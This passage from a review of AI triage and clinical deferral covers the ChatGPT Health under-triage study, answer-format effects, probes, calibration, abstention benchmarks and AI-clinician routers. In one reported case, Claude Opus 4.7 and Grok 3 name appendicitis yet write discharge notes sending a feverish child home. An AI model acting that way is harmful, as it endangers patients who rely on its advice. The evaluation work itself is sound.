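The effect is clearer than any harm it caused. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Thirty of the 32 changes that followed a minimising remark stayed within the levels the physicians accepted. When the correct level was clearly C or D, the tool under-triaged slightly fewer responses with such a remark than without one, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

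Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave some of the same prompts to Claude Opus 4.6 in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, and found it more vulnerable to minimising remarks. For the ketoacidosis patient who reported only symptoms, the model recommended emergency care in all eight variations without a minimising remark, but in only one of the eight that included one. A developer therefore has to test for this effect in the model the service will use.

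The study found no significant effect of race, but it could not rule one out. Under-triage was 2.7 percentage points more common for Black patients, and the true difference could be anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher.

### Erratic suicide warnings

ChatGPT Health can show a banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a US helpline. One vignette describes a 27-year-old who has had suicidal thoughts for weeks, has thought about an overdose and wants help. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms, but in none when it also included normal blood test results, which don't affect the danger.

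The researchers then wrote more scenarios, for a total of seven. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. The written advice was better, and in the two psychiatric scenarios with one correct level, only one of 64 responses was not urgent enough.

The banner appeared in 17% of responses to patients who mentioned a method and in 24% of responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts who did not. In each of these groups, a single scenario produced all the banners. The banner appeared least often, in 6% of responses, for a patient who only wished not to wake up. In Mount Sinai's announcement, senior author Girish Nadkarni described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the counts support a weaker claim. In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers wrote that they had found no systematic relationship with severity.

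"Erratic" therefore describes the warning better than "inverted", but an erratic warning is still a serious fault. An operator who wants every patient with suicidal thoughts to see a helpline number or reach a person cannot rely on a trigger that irrelevant blood tests may switch off.

### Forcing a single-letter answer

OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. People do not usually ask a chatbot to answer with one of four letters or forbid it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much these constraints matter in two experiments, which gave opposite results.

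For the first, the researchers used LLMs to draft 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction. Five models were right 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% when they replied freely to patient-style messages. The researchers then changed only the form of the answer in the asthma scenario. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care in 25 attempts.

| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
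|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

For three of the models, the forced letter appears to have caused the failure. But this result came from a newly written asthma case and did not hold for the original cases.

The second experiment used the 60 original vignettes and six models, including the newer GPT-5.4. The researchers rewrote each vignette as a patient might phrase it, without adding or removing facts. A doctor checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. The next table shows how often the models sent the four emergency patients to the emergency department. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also classified all the free-text answers, including their own. The table gives a range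 where their classifications differed.

| Emergency vignette | Original prompt, forced letter | Patient's wording, free text | Patient's wording, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with test results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3–6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma with test results | 12 of 12 | 7–8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
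| Under-triage rate | 17% | 50% | 21% |

This time, free text had the lowest accuracy over all 60 vignettes, at 78.7%, compared with 81.8% for the original prompt and 84.4% for the patient's wording with a forced letter. The researchers had argued in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation corrects poor triage, but they withdrew that as a general claim.

Much of the free-text penalty probably comes from the scale. Every emergency answer that scored too low received a C, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". But the answers about asthma without test results told the patient to be seen that day, within hours, at urgent care or an emergency department. The scale has no level for "today", so the classifiers had to choose a level either slower or faster than the advice. A patient who follows the same-day advice is much safer than one who waits two days.

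The scoring may not explain the whole difference between formats. The models answered separately in each format, so they may also have given different advice when they had to choose a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two explanations.

Their reply shows that 52% is not a stable measure of how AI handles emergencies. It does not show that ChatGPT Health handles them well, because the tool was unavailable in their region and they could not test it. They note that it missed only one of the four emergencies when the prompt had no minimising remark or obstacle to care and described a white man. That result makes the tool look better than it was, because in the symptoms-only asthma case it recommended emergency care in only one of 16 variations, which was the one they cite.

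### Whether a conditional answer is a safe referral

About 60% of the free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the model did not know. For example, the model usually told the ketoacidosis patient to check his glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not take them.

In a follow-up from May, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) labelled such answers "deferred" if the recommendation depended on further information from the patient and the model did not commit to one level. This is stricter than counting every answer that contains an "if". Two classifiers agreed on the label for four of 60 answers from Gemma 3 12B, two from Qwen3-8B and none from Gemma 3 4B, all small models that anyone can download.

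In one deferred answer, Gemma told a patient with symptoms of high blood pressure to go to the emergency room if the reading was over 180/120. It advised a clinic visit that day or the next for a reading of 140 to 180, and a visit within two weeks for a lower one. It also asked for the patient's reading. A clinician reviewed Gemma's four deferred answers and judged three appropriate.

A good conditional answer can still be an incomplete referral because it leaves the routing decision to the patient. No clinician will see the case unless the patient measures correctly, understands the result and acts on it. The ketoacidosis advice is fairly safe because it covers a patient who cannot take the readings. The blood pressure advice, as the researchers summarise it, does not say what someone without a monitor should do. If that patient never replies, the case stays on the automated pathway.

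An operator could count a conditional answer as a safe referral if the patient can do the check promptly, a patient who doesn't do it is sent to a clinician, and the system follows up when nobody replies. Telling the man with the sore calf to see a doctor if it swells would not qualify, because he cannot rule out a clot at home.

Clinicians also disagree about when a firm answer is needed. In the main study, a clinician rated two sampled answers about symptoms-only emergencies as safe and agreed that C was the right level. In the follow-up, a clinician objected to a hedged answer about the symptoms-only asthma case because the patient needed a definite, urgent recommendation.

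### Signs of danger inside the model

ChatGPT Health named a danger sign in its explanation of the asthma case but did not reflect it in its recommendation. Researchers have tested whether models' internal states, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, also contain information about urgency that is missing from the model's recommendations. They train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from those numbers whether a case is urgent. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random urgent case above a random non-urgent one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

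In the follow-up, probes scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on the vignette text, whichever answer format came next. The scores were partly guaranteed to be similar across formats because these models process text from left to right. The answer instructions came after the case, so they could not affect how the models processed it.

When the models had to answer with a letter, the probe's score just before the answer fell to 0.87 for Gemma 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 12B and 0.53, close to guessing, for Qwen. Features that respond to medical content were inactive at that point, and in the Gemma models, features tied to the multiple-choice instructions accounted for over 91% of the measured influence on the letter. The format effect therefore seems to arise close to when the model chooses an answer, after it has processed the case.

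However, the urgency signal weakened about as much before free-text answers, so the weakening alone cannot explain why the formats gave different results. The effect on accuracy also varied by model.

| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% |

Answering in free text instead of by letter helped the smallest model and hurt the other two, although the difference for Qwen could be due to chance. Shuffling which letter stood for which option raised Gemma 4B's forced-letter accuracy to 69.8%, so most of its difficulty with that format came from the original assignment of letters to options.

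In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the gap between a model's internal states and its advice. They used 400 cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. A probe of Qwen 2.5 7B, another small model, scored 98.2%, but the model's written answers flagged only 45% of the hazards, which the researchers describe as a gap of 53 percentage points.

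The real gap is probably much smaller, because the software that searched the answers for recommendations missed phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better version found that the model had flagged 73% of the hazards, which cuts the gap to 25 points. Subtracting these figures is also questionable, since one is a ranking score and the other is the share of hazards found.

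The mix of cases may have helped the probe too. Doctors had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients or notes about them. A probe that learned only to tell the two kinds of writing apart would score about 83%. The actual probe scored well above that, so it probably detected some medical content, but it might do worse on real messages alone.

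Even with the better software, the model missed 39 hazards, and the researchers could not reliably fix such errors by altering its internal states. Their best method corrected 19 of 79 misses but made four of 65 correct detections wrong. Another method corrected 17 of 85 misses but made 25 of 47 correct detections wrong.

Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a separate monitor that sends cases to a person. For a router, this is more promising than correcting the answer, because the monitor only has to recognise that a clinician should review the case. The monitor would need testing on many more real hazards, since the study's real messages contained only 12.

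### Retests on later models

According to the supplement, ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, a small model, in January 2026. Later and larger models have not clearly solved the problem. The six models in the second format experiment were right 81.8% of the time with the original prompt, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same 60 prompts.

Adding instructions on clinical reasoning helped some models and hurt others. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used a prompt that told the model to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition was from how soon the patient needed care. With this prompt, GPT-5.3 Instant's score rose from 74.2% in ordinary free text to 90.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 66.7%. The researchers ran each case only once, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

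*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models, including newer ones, on questions about breathing problems. Of the 50 high-risk responses from each model, 8% of ChatGPT-5.5's, 16% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 22% of Grok 4.1's under-triaged the case. These rates are lower than ChatGPT Health's for asthma, but the cases were different, so the comparison does not show how much the models have improved. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) also found under-triage of the most urgent patients, this time using hospital records. The better of two LLM triage tools gave 67% of patients at the highest emergency level a lower one.

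### From vignettes to patients

Vignettes are good at exposing specific faults because researchers know the intended answer, can include emergencies that are rare in ordinary use, and can change one detail while keeping the rest the same. This control let researchers show that adding normal blood tests made the suicide banner disappear.

Vignettes cannot measure the error rate among real patients, because that rate depends on which patients use the system. Suppose 1,000 people with emergencies use ChatGPT Health, of whom 50 have asthma attacks like the one in the study, 50 have ketoacidosis and 900 have textbook emergencies. At the study's error rates for each type of case, it would under-triage about 52 of them, or 5%. If 500 had asthma attacks, 50 had ketoacidosis and 450 had textbook emergencies, it would under-triage about 445 at the same rates, or 45%.

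It is also unclear whether vignettes make triage too easy or too hard. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice, so real results are unlikely to be better than the vignette results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real users can answer questions and take measurements, which a single message does not allow. They propose scripting the patient's replies so that researchers could score the model's decision after its questions have been answered.

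The intended answers are also open to dispute. A clinician re-examined 15 contested free-text answers and chose an urgency level within the study's accepted range in only six cases. These cases were deliberately difficult, so the disagreement over all 60 vignettes is probably smaller. But the emergency category contains only two illnesses, so one disputed case can change the results a lot.

Ranji argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the decisive test is how these tools perform in real triage. A vignette ends with the model's answer, so it cannot show whether the man with asthma waited two days or went to hospital when his breathing got worse.

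## Tests of whether models recognise their limits

ChatGPT Health's mistake about the asthma patient would have mattered less if the answer had been flagged as doubtful and sent to a clinician. For every case, a router needs a numerical signal of doubt that it can compare with a referral threshold. Developers can choose among several such signals. In most medical tests so far, models have answered when they should have declined to.

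### Five signals and how to compute them

The table shows each signal for the man with the sore calf, using invented numbers.

| Signal | How to compute it | Sore calf |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | "92% sure it is a strain" |
| Token probabilities | Compare the probabilities the model gives to the wording of each possible answer | 0.46 for "strain" and 0.04 for "clot", or 92% to 8% |
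| Agreement across repeated answers | Ask the same question many times, with some randomness | "Strain" in 9 of 10 answers |
| Disagreement between agents | Give the case to several agents or models and count the votes | "Strain" from four of five agents |
| Conformal prediction | List every answer above a cut-off set on past cases | "Strain" only |

A model generates its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its answer, so it need not match how often the model is right. Some models cannot provide it at all. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) took a small medical model they had trained to give bare answers and asked it to add its confidence. They got a usable number in none of 726 cases.

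Token probabilities are the probabilities that a language model assigns, at each step of writing, to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, and dividing that by the total for all the candidate answers converts it to a percentage. Longer answers tend to score lower because they have more tokens, so "deep vein thrombosis" may score lower than "clot". Some companies also withhold the probabilities for their reasoning models.

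Agents can also vote on whether to escalate a case, as in Tiered Agentic Oversight.

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a list of answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The developer takes past cases with known answers and notes the probability that the model gave to the right answer in each. If it was at least 15% in nine cases out of ten, the cut-off is 15%, and the list for each new case contains every answer at or above it. A router could keep cases with one answer on the list and refer the rest.

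This router would not refer the man with the sore calf, because 8% is below the cut-off. The 90% rate is an average over all cases, so if most patients have strains and colds, the list could omit nearly every clot and still meet the target. A router that uses the other signals can make the same mistake if it uses only the most likely answer, as Chow's rule does.

### Measuring calibration

A calibrated model is right about as often as its confidence implies. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, and it gives the other 100 with 60% confidence and gets 55 right. Its confidence is 10 percentage points too high in the first group and 5 in the second. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

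ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here it is 7.5 percentage points, or 0.075.

A model can have a low calibration error and still give no useful signal about which cases to refer. If it assigns 80% confidence to every answer and gets 80% of them right, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The average can also hide a serious problem in a small group of cases. If a model is perfectly calibrated on 950 common cases but assigns 90% confidence to its answers on 50 rare ones and gets only half of those right, its overall calibration error is 2 percentage points.

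Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the reliability of models' uncertainty depends on the clinical specialty and the type of question. An operator should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of case the system handles. The check should include patients unlike any in the model's training data. Maximin Lange, who tested models with colleagues at King's College London and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the models gave the same confidence scores for such patients as for textbook cases.

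### Questions without a right answer

Abstention benchmarks test whether a model will decline to answer when it should. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) took 990 multiple-choice questions from two medical benchmarks, one American and one African. They removed the correct option from half of the questions and told five models to abstain if no option was appropriate. The models still chose a wrong option for 53% to 82% of the altered questions.

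A stricter instruction to abstain unless they were highly confident that an option was correct reduced the models' average from about 70% to 48%. Four of the models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the questions that still had a right answer. Grok 3 improved most on the unanswerable questions but lost more accuracy on the others, so part of its improvement came from being more reluctant to answer any question.

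Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* and added an "I abstain" option. The models seldom chose it, even when the researchers showed them the answer options without the question.

Real patients are more likely to leave out a detail than to supply a list of wrong answers. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used a model to delete key facts from exam questions. Human reviewers thought models should abstain on 78% of the altered questions they checked. The tested models abstained on only 13% of the questions where the reviewers thought they should.

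When the models did abstain, the reviewers agreed 71% of the time. Machcha and colleagues conclude that unnecessary abstention was rare, but a model that abstained at random would have been right about 78% of the time. The results therefore give no evidence that the models chose when to abstain better than chance. The sample may be tiny, since the percentages would fit 49 questions with seven abstentions, five of them justified. More step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem. In one family of models, turning on a reasoning mode slightly improved accuracy but made abstention less common.

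These tests show that models tend to answer rather than decline, but exams reward guessing and most training questions have an answer. A model that picks the least bad option in an exam might still refer a sick patient to a doctor.

### Questions that sound harmless

Handler and colleagues also used 861 health conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with scoring criteria written by physicians. They counted an answer as premature if the model gave advice when it should instead have asked a question, expressed doubt or sent the patient for care.

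| Type of question | Premature answers, range across five models |
|---|---|
| Missing information, possibly urgent | 5–36% |
| Missing information, apparently low-risk | 73–96% |

The models were much more careful when the question contained an obvious sign of danger. They would probably be careful with a patient who describes crushing chest pain, but may be less careful with the man with the sore calf, who asks about stretches and mentions the flight only in passing.

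The higher range overstates the danger, because the test counted any direct answer given without asking for clarification as premature. When a patient described recurrent hand tremors, Grok 3 listed possible causes and gave interim advice before recommending follow-up care. That answer scored badly but would probably have done little harm. Two of the five models under test also judged all the answers, although their judgments agreed fairly well.

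The same researchers tried 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. One described a five-year-old with fever and classic signs of appendicitis, and asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 3 endorsed the plan, with and without an added safety instruction. In some of these answers, as in the asthma case, the model identified the danger but did not act on it, naming appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis and still writing the discharge notes. A signal that measured only the model's confidence in its diagnosis would not have flagged these answers.

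### Triage as a conversation unfolds

A system that talks to patients also has to decide when it has enough information. In September 2026, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, using conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. Software generated 425 of them from emergency department cases, and clinicians wrote another 50. Six models assigned levels on the Emergency Severity Index after the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint, and again after 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the remaining turns.

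The researchers measured agreement with the correct level using a weighted kappa, which counts a mistake of two levels four times as heavily as a mistake of one. The models scored 0.59 to 0.70 with the completed patient record. With the generated conversations, they scored 0.32 to 0.47 after the opening and 0.33 to 0.46 after the whole conversation, so about sixteen further turns of questions, answers and vital signs brought no general improvement.

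In a separate test, the models could commit to a level or wait for the next part of the conversation. Three clinicians did the same with 50 of the generated conversations.

| | Decided by the halfway point | Agreement with the correct level, 50 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4, small | 89% | 0.01 |
| Gemma 4, large | 75% | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3.5, small | 74% | 0.02 |
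| Qwen 3.5, large | 68% | 0.20 |
| Three clinicians | Tended to decide later | 0.89–0.94 |

Four of the six models committed most often at the 25% mark, Claude at the 50% mark, and the small Gemma model straight after the opening.

The clinicians were co-authors of the study with three months to two years of experience in emergency care, and the sample of 50 conversations is small. But these weaknesses don't easily explain such a large gap. The clinicians' scores also show that the conversations contained enough information to choose the right level.

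Forcing the models to wait would probably not have closed the gap, because they did no better when they had to answer at the end. They had trouble using the later evidence. When the researchers tested this by deleting the opening turns of the conversation, agreement at the first checkpoint fell by up to 0.21, but deleting later turns hardly changed the final result.

Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring on the chief complaint. The term fits only partly, since anchoring usually means sticking to whatever came first. Moving the complaint to the end left the models' final agreement about the same, so the content of the complaint seems to have mattered more than its position. Removing the complaint lowered final agreement by only 0.01 to 0.09, so the models could get much of the same information from later turns. But they gained little from those turns when they also had the complaint.

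The renewal patient's initial complaint is "I need more tablets". If she mentions ten turns later that she now sleeps propped up on three pillows, a model with this weakness may still treat her request as routine. Good intake questions will not protect her if her answers do not change the model's decision.

The study also shows that token probabilities can be misleading. On the generated conversations, the small Qwen model gave the correct level a probability of about 11% after the opening and 5% at the end. Spreading the probability evenly over the five levels would have given 20%. These figures are geometric averages, which a few very confident mistakes can pull down sharply. The probability of the correct level fell on the generated conversations in all four models for which the researchers could measure it, and in three of the four on the conversations that clinicians wrote.

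Agreement was no better as a signal. Taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model generally left the results unchanged or made them worse. On the generated conversations, the average agreement between pairs of models was 0.71 to 0.73, well above any model's agreement with the correct level. A router that kept a case because several models agreed would often be relying on a mistake they shared.

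### Rare conditions

Referring uncertain cases can work badly for conditions that seldom appear in the training data. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested specialised classifiers, rather than LLMs, that use records and chest X-rays to detect 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. The main classifier had an overall calibration error of only about 2 percentage points, but it was badly calibrated on individual conditions, especially the less common ones.

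The researchers then had the models set aside their least certain cases. Performance on the remaining cases got worse, even though these should have been easier. The main model's chance of ranking a patient with a condition above one without it fell from 0.74 to an average of 0.71 across different rates of deferral.

For example, suppose 20 patients in 1,000 have a rare disease. The model gives ten of them a 40% chance of having it and the other ten a 2% chance. The system treats 40% as uncertain and refers the first ten to a doctor. It keeps the other ten because it treats 2% as 98% confidence that the patient doesn't have the disease. The only patients with the disease among the kept cases are then the ones the model missed, so its measured sensitivity on those cases is zero.

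A worse score on the kept cases means that the system can be most confident about the patients whose illness it has missed. Deferral did not necessarily harm patients overall, because the first ten patients still benefited from referral.

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

Passing low-confidence cases to a larger model is a cheaper alternative to referral. Tang and Chen cite a 2025 study in which Fanconi and van der Schaar found that using the same confidence signal to choose which cases to pass on did not improve cost-efficiency on medical questions.

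The likely reason is that the larger model receives only the cases in which the smaller one has low confidence. Suppose the smaller model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases and passes on the 200 cases with the lowest confidence scores. If those scores are unrelated to its accuracy, the 200 cases contain about 20 of the mistakes. A larger model that corrects half of them fixes about ten, and the other 80 mistakes never reach it. If the scores are more informative and the 200 cases contain 70 of the mistakes, the same larger model fixes 35. The benefit depends as much on the confidence scores as on the larger model, and the same is true when the cases go to a clinician instead.

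### Methods that improve the signal

There is evidence that training can make a model's confidence much more accurate. Tang and Chen built two versions of the same small medical model. One wrote its answer as text. The other, OmniMed-Jev, gave a probability for each possible answer, and the researchers trained it directly on those probabilities.

| Task on medical images | Calibration error, text version | Calibration error, OmniMed-Jev |
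|---|---|---|
| Choosing a class | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Detecting findings on chest X-rays | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Counting blood cells | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Estimating a measurement | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The comparison somewhat favours OmniMed-Jev, because it learned from more separate training targets and the researchers had to reconstruct the text version's probabilities from its tokens. The test images for both versions came from the same sources as their training images. Even so, errors of 0.01 to 0.09 are small enough that an operator could use a moderately high confidence threshold without adjusting it, but they could be too large for a referral threshold of 2.5%.

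Better calibration does not necessarily make mistakes easier to find. On the classification task, the text version's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as OmniMed-Jev's did (resolution scores of 0.094 and 0.086), so training had mainly corrected the confidence values. Lechuga López and colleagues saw the same limit when they rescaled their model's probabilities after training. Its overall calibration error fell slightly, but its performance on the kept cases did not change, because this kind of rescaling barely changes the order of the cases.

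Giving rare conditions more weight during training worked better, raising the ranking score on the kept cases from 0.71 to 0.76, even though the overall calibration error rose from 2.1 to 4.9 points. A developer who chose the model with the lowest overall calibration error would have picked the worse one for deferral.

Instructions also help. In the HealthBench test, a prompt telling models to recommend immediate care when a situation might be life-threatening reduced Claude Opus 4.7's premature answers to urgent questions from 12.3% to 4.5%, and Grok 3's from 19.6% to 6.1%. Newer models also do better on some tests. GPT-5.4 gave the fewest premature answers across all the HealthBench conversations, at 21%, against 45% for the older DeepSeek R1. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on the questions designed to provoke unsafe answers, with 59%, but worst on the exam questions without a right answer. GPT-5.4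 and Claude Opus 4.7 now have successors, so these rates may be out of date.

Confidence is therefore worth using where an operator has checked that it ranks cases well, as it did for Doku's hospital model.

### Errors that confidence cannot catch

Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous mistakes, 70 with low confidence and 30 with very high confidence. Referring cases below a confidence threshold can catch the 70, but to catch the other 30, the operator would have to raise the threshold until the system referred almost every patient. The confident mistakes need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

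One option is a fixed rule to refer any patient with a particular danger sign. The Emergency Severity Index already has rules like this. A nurse who is about to give an adult level 3 should consider level 2 if the pulse is over 100, the breathing rate is over 20 a minute or the oxygen level is below 92%. For the man with the sore calf, the rule could be to refer anyone with pain in one calf after a long journey.

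The rule should run in ordinary software outside the model. Srirag and colleagues put the whole index, including its limits for vital signs, in the models' instructions, yet every model still under-triaged patients at the most urgent level. But models may be good at finding the facts the rule uses. When the researchers asked Claude and GPT to list danger signs in the later turns of the clinician-written conversations, the two models agreed on an average of five signs in the most urgent cases and 0.8 in the least urgent. A developer could have the model extract the signs and use fixed rules to decide what to do about them, though Srirag and colleagues did not test this combination.

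Rules can find serious cases with relatively few extra referrals if they catch mistakes that the threshold misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, the system kept 7,860 cases at the less cautious setting, and 20 of them were serious. Suppose a set of rules would flag 12 of the 20 and 5% of the others. The rules would add 404 referrals, or about 34 for each serious case found, compared with 148 when the operator lowered the threshold. Rules that flagged only cases the model already doubted would find no more serious cases.

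Rules cover only the dangers their writers anticipated. The asthma patient's oxygen level was 93% to 94%, so the oxygen rule would have missed him, and catching him would have required another rule about inhalers that give only partial relief. Every added rule also leads to some healthy people being referred, because a sign such as a pulse over 100 may come from sepsis or from having just climbed the stairs.

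A random audit can find dangers that nobody anticipated. Clinicians review a random sample of the cases the system cleared, including those it was most confident about. Reviewing only the doubtful ones would miss the same errors that got past the threshold. The reviewers also need to contact patients, because rereading a message about a sore calf will not show whether the patient had a clot.

The audit sample has to be large. With 20 serious cases among the 7,860 cleared that month, an audit of 300 would miss all of them 46% of the time, and the operator would have to review about 1,100 to have a 95% chance of finding one. If an audit of 300 finds no missed referrals, the true rate is probably below 1%, but that could still mean up to 78 missed referrals that month. Unless clinicians do the audit within hours, it will also come too late for many of the patients it identifies. It mainly helps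 the operator decide which rule to add next and check whether the threshold is as safe as the model's confidence suggests.

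## Comparisons of AI and clinicians on recorded cases

The learning-to-defer rule requires both the clinician's error rate and the software's, but tests of a model's confidence measure only the software's. Researchers can measure both using recorded cases, where the diagnosis is already established, by giving the software and doctors the same facts and counting how often each is right.

### A larger lead on the harder cases

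MAI-DxO, a system from Microsoft, uses several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. It starts with a few facts about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and revises its list of possible diagnoses until it settles on one. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that added emergency department cases. The table gives the results from the study's abstract, as quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026).

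| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard published cases | 83.2% | 36.1% | 47.1 |
| 325 more typical emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% | 33.5 |

If a router had sent these hard published cases to the generalists instead of leaving them with the AI, the share of patients diagnosed correctly would have fallen from 83% to 36%.

However, the software's lead was larger on the published cases mostly because the doctors did worse on them. The doctors were 10.7 points less accurate than on the emergency cases, while the software was 2.9 points more accurate. Generalists would not normally handle such cases alone. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that these patients usually go to specialists or multispecialty teams, and the study included neither. Referral to a specialist who diagnoses more than 83% of such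 cases correctly would still help the patient.

Access to reference material also explains part of the gap. The doctors scored 36% on the published cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

The published cases are hard to diagnose, which is different from being complex. The renewal patient has three interacting diseases, but her doctors have already diagnosed them. The study does not test whether software or a doctor would manage her drugs better.

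Every patient in the emergency cases was later admitted to hospital, so the cases cannot be used to test whether a router can tell such patients apart from those who can safely go home. The encounters were also simulated from written records, so the doctors could not see how ill a patient looked.

AI's lead over clinicians varies a lot between studies. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct emergency diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. This 12-point lead is about a third of MAI-DxO's lead on emergency cases. The studies used different cases, doctors and scoring, so the lead in a particular service could be quite different from either figure.

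Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess the same patients independently. The study would not rely on written cases. EconoTimes reports no start date.

### Cases that only one of them gets right

Even a fair comparison of average accuracy doesn't show how often doctors are right when the software is wrong, which limits how much referral can improve accuracy. MAI-DxO missed 16.8% of the published cases. A perfect router could have reached 100% accuracy if the generalists had solved all of those cases, but referral could not have corrected any diagnoses if they had missed them all.

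In an intermediate case, the doctors would be right on 36% of the cases the software missed, the same as their overall rate. A router that always picked the correct answer when either had it would then reach about 89%, a gain of six points. The same calculation for the emergency cases gives a gain of nine points, from 80% to about 90%. A real router would sometimes pick wrongly, so it would gain less.

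Clinicians who are less accurate than the software on average can therefore still be worth consulting, but only on the cases where they do better. To find those cases, a developer needs records of the software's answer, the clinician's answer and the correct answer for each patient.

### Routers trained on recorded readings

Medical images provide the best records of this kind. In the chest X-ray study mentioned earlier, Sun and colleagues asked whether each of 324 X-rays showed any of 14 findings, such as a fracture or fluid around the lungs. The software was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists 91.9%, and radiologists who could see the software's answer 92.3%.

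Their router chose among these three options, leaving 61.8% of decisions to the software, and reached 97.5% accuracy. The software and the radiologists performed almost equally well on average but were good at different findings, so there was a lot to gain from choosing between them.

The router did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding, without the image, the software's confidence or any measure of complexity. A developer could apply the same idea to patients' messages by comparing software and clinicians on each type of request. The comparison might show, for example, that the software should refer every message about a sore calf but answer most questions about drug interactions itself.

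The 61.8% has a limitation, though. A router that decides only by the type of finding sends the same types to a radiologist on every X-ray, so a radiologist still has to open every image.

The size of the improvement is also surprising. A router that could choose only between the software and an unassisted radiologist scored 92.0%, no better than the software alone. Sun and colleagues suspect that this router learned quirks of a small dataset. But the three-way router learned from the same X-rays, and the option it added was only 0.3 points more accurate than the software on average.

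The researchers repeated the test on two larger datasets, where the three-way router scored 98.8% and 96.9%. These results are weaker support than they seem, because only the radiologists' unassisted readings were real. The researchers simulated the software's answers and the assisted readings by flipping correct answers at a rate chosen for each finding, and a router that learns which option is best for each finding will do well on data built that way.

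The estimate of the radiologists' skill in the main dataset is also uncertain, because the researchers pooled the readings. An average of several radiologists' readings is often more accurate than a single reading, and a referred patient may get only a single reading.

### Higher accuracy with more missed disease

Zhan (2026), in *MPD2-Router*, tested a router for cases of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The router uses the software's uncertainty, the quality of the photograph, the shape of the optic nerve and how unusual the image is to determine whether to defer a case and which available expert should take it. It follows earlier systems such as CoDoC, a method for deferring cases to clinicians that Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

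The router left 56.3% of 899 photographs to the software and deferred the rest. The counts below follow from the study's percentages.

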